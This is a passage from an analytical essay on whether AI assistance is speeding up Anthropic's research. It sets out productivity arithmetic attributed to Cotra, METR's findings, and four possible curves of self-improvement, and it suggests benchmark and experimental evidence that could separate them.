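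Cotra works through the other two steps backwards, from the company's pace to the researcher's. If software and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. If software used to contribute two-thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Better software requires both labour and compute for experiments. If the two count equally, software improves in proportion to the square root of labour, so a threefold speed-up in software requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra estimates that research labour must increase roughly four- to ninefold.

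The next table runs the same calculation forwards, assuming that software and training compute contributed equally to earlier progress. The last column lowers labour's weight to a third, in line with an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues of how much of the cost of developing a model goes to salaries.

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Overall pace, labour's weight one half | Overall pace, labour's weight one third |
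|---|---|---|
| 2.83 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 27 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

An eightfold increase in code therefore speeds up the company's progress by only 20 to 30 per cent. Doubling the pace requires a ninefold or even 27-fold gain, which is a lot to claim about how much AI helps researchers.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a strict test for such claims. A gain of 4 means Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. Its author considered a gain that large very unlikely for Mythos. Cotra has the same kind of gain in mind, and warns against picturing each researcher as a team of ten, because a team has to coordinate and duplicates work in ways that one person with ten times as many hours in the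 day would not.

Cotra also explains why a doubled pace gets harder to sustain. Suppose research effort had to double every year to keep software improving at its old pace. If software improves twice as fast, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, so effort has to quadruple every year. New staff and chips still supply one doubling, which leaves AI to supply the other. Labour has only half the weight in research effort, so AI's boost to labour has to quadruple each year to supply that doubling.

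In this example, a gain of 4 is enough to double the pace of software at first, but a year later it has to reach 16. If the gain stays at 4, software will be improving only 1.33 times as fast as before after one year, and 1.14 times after two. (These figures ignore duplicated effort.)

Cotra estimates that, after several months of faster progress, researchers need a gain of perhaps 10, and finds this surprisingly close to the 12 that staff report. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate could easily be half or double that, as the table shows, and the staff polls are unreliable.

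The increase over time is also hard to reconcile with the polls. If an overall doubling means that software improves three times as fast, then by the same reasoning AI's boost to labour must rise sixteenfold a year. Even doubling every four months would raise it only eightfold. The old pace may have needed less growth in effort than this example assumes. If not, either AI is not causing the whole speed-up or the pace will soon ease.

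Naam found slow progress in OpenAI's data on its own research work, which also suggests a smaller effect. On his reading, OpenAI's systems can complete research tasks of only about 15 minutes with 80 per cent success. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 could already complete 70-minute tasks from METR's benchmark at the same success rate.

These data don't contradict METR's finding. An assistant whose work needs checking every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. But if the tasks AI completes reliably are barely getting longer, it is harder to see how its contribution could multiply every year. The comparison involves two companies with different models, so it can't establish what is happening at either one.

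### Four curves that fit one doubling

Even if METR is right about the pace and AI caused all of the speed-up, self-improvement could take very different paths. The table shows four, each with two years' worth of progress at the old pace between October 2025 and October 2026. The entries are total progress since October 2025, in years at the old pace.

| Path | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
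|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed boost that fades | 1.2 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| New constant pace | 1.0 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Pace that rises exponentially | 0.7 | 2 | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| Hyperbola | 0.6 | 2 | None | None |

In the first row, AI's contribution jumps once and then stays constant while ideas get harder to find. As in the earlier example, research effort would have doubled every year without AI. Progress starts at three times the old pace and falls to 1.5 times after a year.

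In the second row, AI's contribution grows just fast enough to hold the pace at twice the old one, so capability follows a faster exponential. In the third, the growth rate grows exponentially from the old pace, so capability is a double exponential. The hyperbola has its singularity in January 2027, so it has no value at the last two dates. The January date comes from assuming that the whole curve left the old pace in October 2025 and that nothing except AI affected it, so it is not a forecast.

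The paths differ only slightly during the first year. A year at the old pace adds about 8 points to the public index. In April 2026, the second and third paths are therefore between 2 and 3 points apart, a difference that one unusually good or bad model could hide. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, which would favour the lower half of the table. It also found no strong diminishing returns, which counts against the first row. METR is not confident of that finding, though, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

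Some of the most alarming forecasts assume one of the lower rows. 80,000 Hours describes how two years of progress could take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. These intervals again form Solomonoff's series and add up to two years, which would put a singularity in October 2027. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. METR's result makes compounding more plausible but doesn't establish it, since a single doubling would look much the same even if the pace never rose again.

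### Observations that would separate them

More benchmark scores would be most useful for telling the lower two rows apart. By April 2027, Anthropic's models would score about 11 points higher with an exponentially rising pace than with a constant doubled pace. The upper two rows would differ by less than 3 points at that date and by about 5 points in October 2027, so a slowly fading boost could be mistaken for a lasting one for two years.

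Epoch AI has a suitable method for such a comparison. Its researchers fit several curves to past data, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and check how well each predicts data they held back. Scores from 2027 would make the test stricter, because nobody could have chosen the curves with those results in mind.

The scores would have to include unreleased models and the dates their training finished, because released models alone could still show just a single step at Mythos. Anthropic's newer models make that reading difficult. If later models continue the steeper line after the effect of Mythos's size has passed, Ord's explanation will become less likely.

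Generation times would provide separate evidence. According to The Indian Express, three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Outsiders cannot calculate the generation time from these short gaps, because the training runs may have overlapped. They would need to know when each run began and how long the company took to put the new model to work on the next one. A steady generation time would rule out the hyperbola, but not the double exponential.

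If AI assistance drives the speed-up, companies that use similarly capable internal models as heavily as Anthropic does should speed up by similar amounts. If only Anthropic speeds up, catching up becomes a better explanation. Progress on work that cannot be graded automatically would show whether the speed-up extends beyond well-specified tasks.

Anthropic could test the cause most directly by giving randomly chosen research teams more or less access to its best model, a version of the experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. METR had trouble with developers who refused to work without AI, which suggests that such limits would be unpopular. But an employer can set them for whole teams and could measure what the teams discover instead of asking people how much faster they feel.
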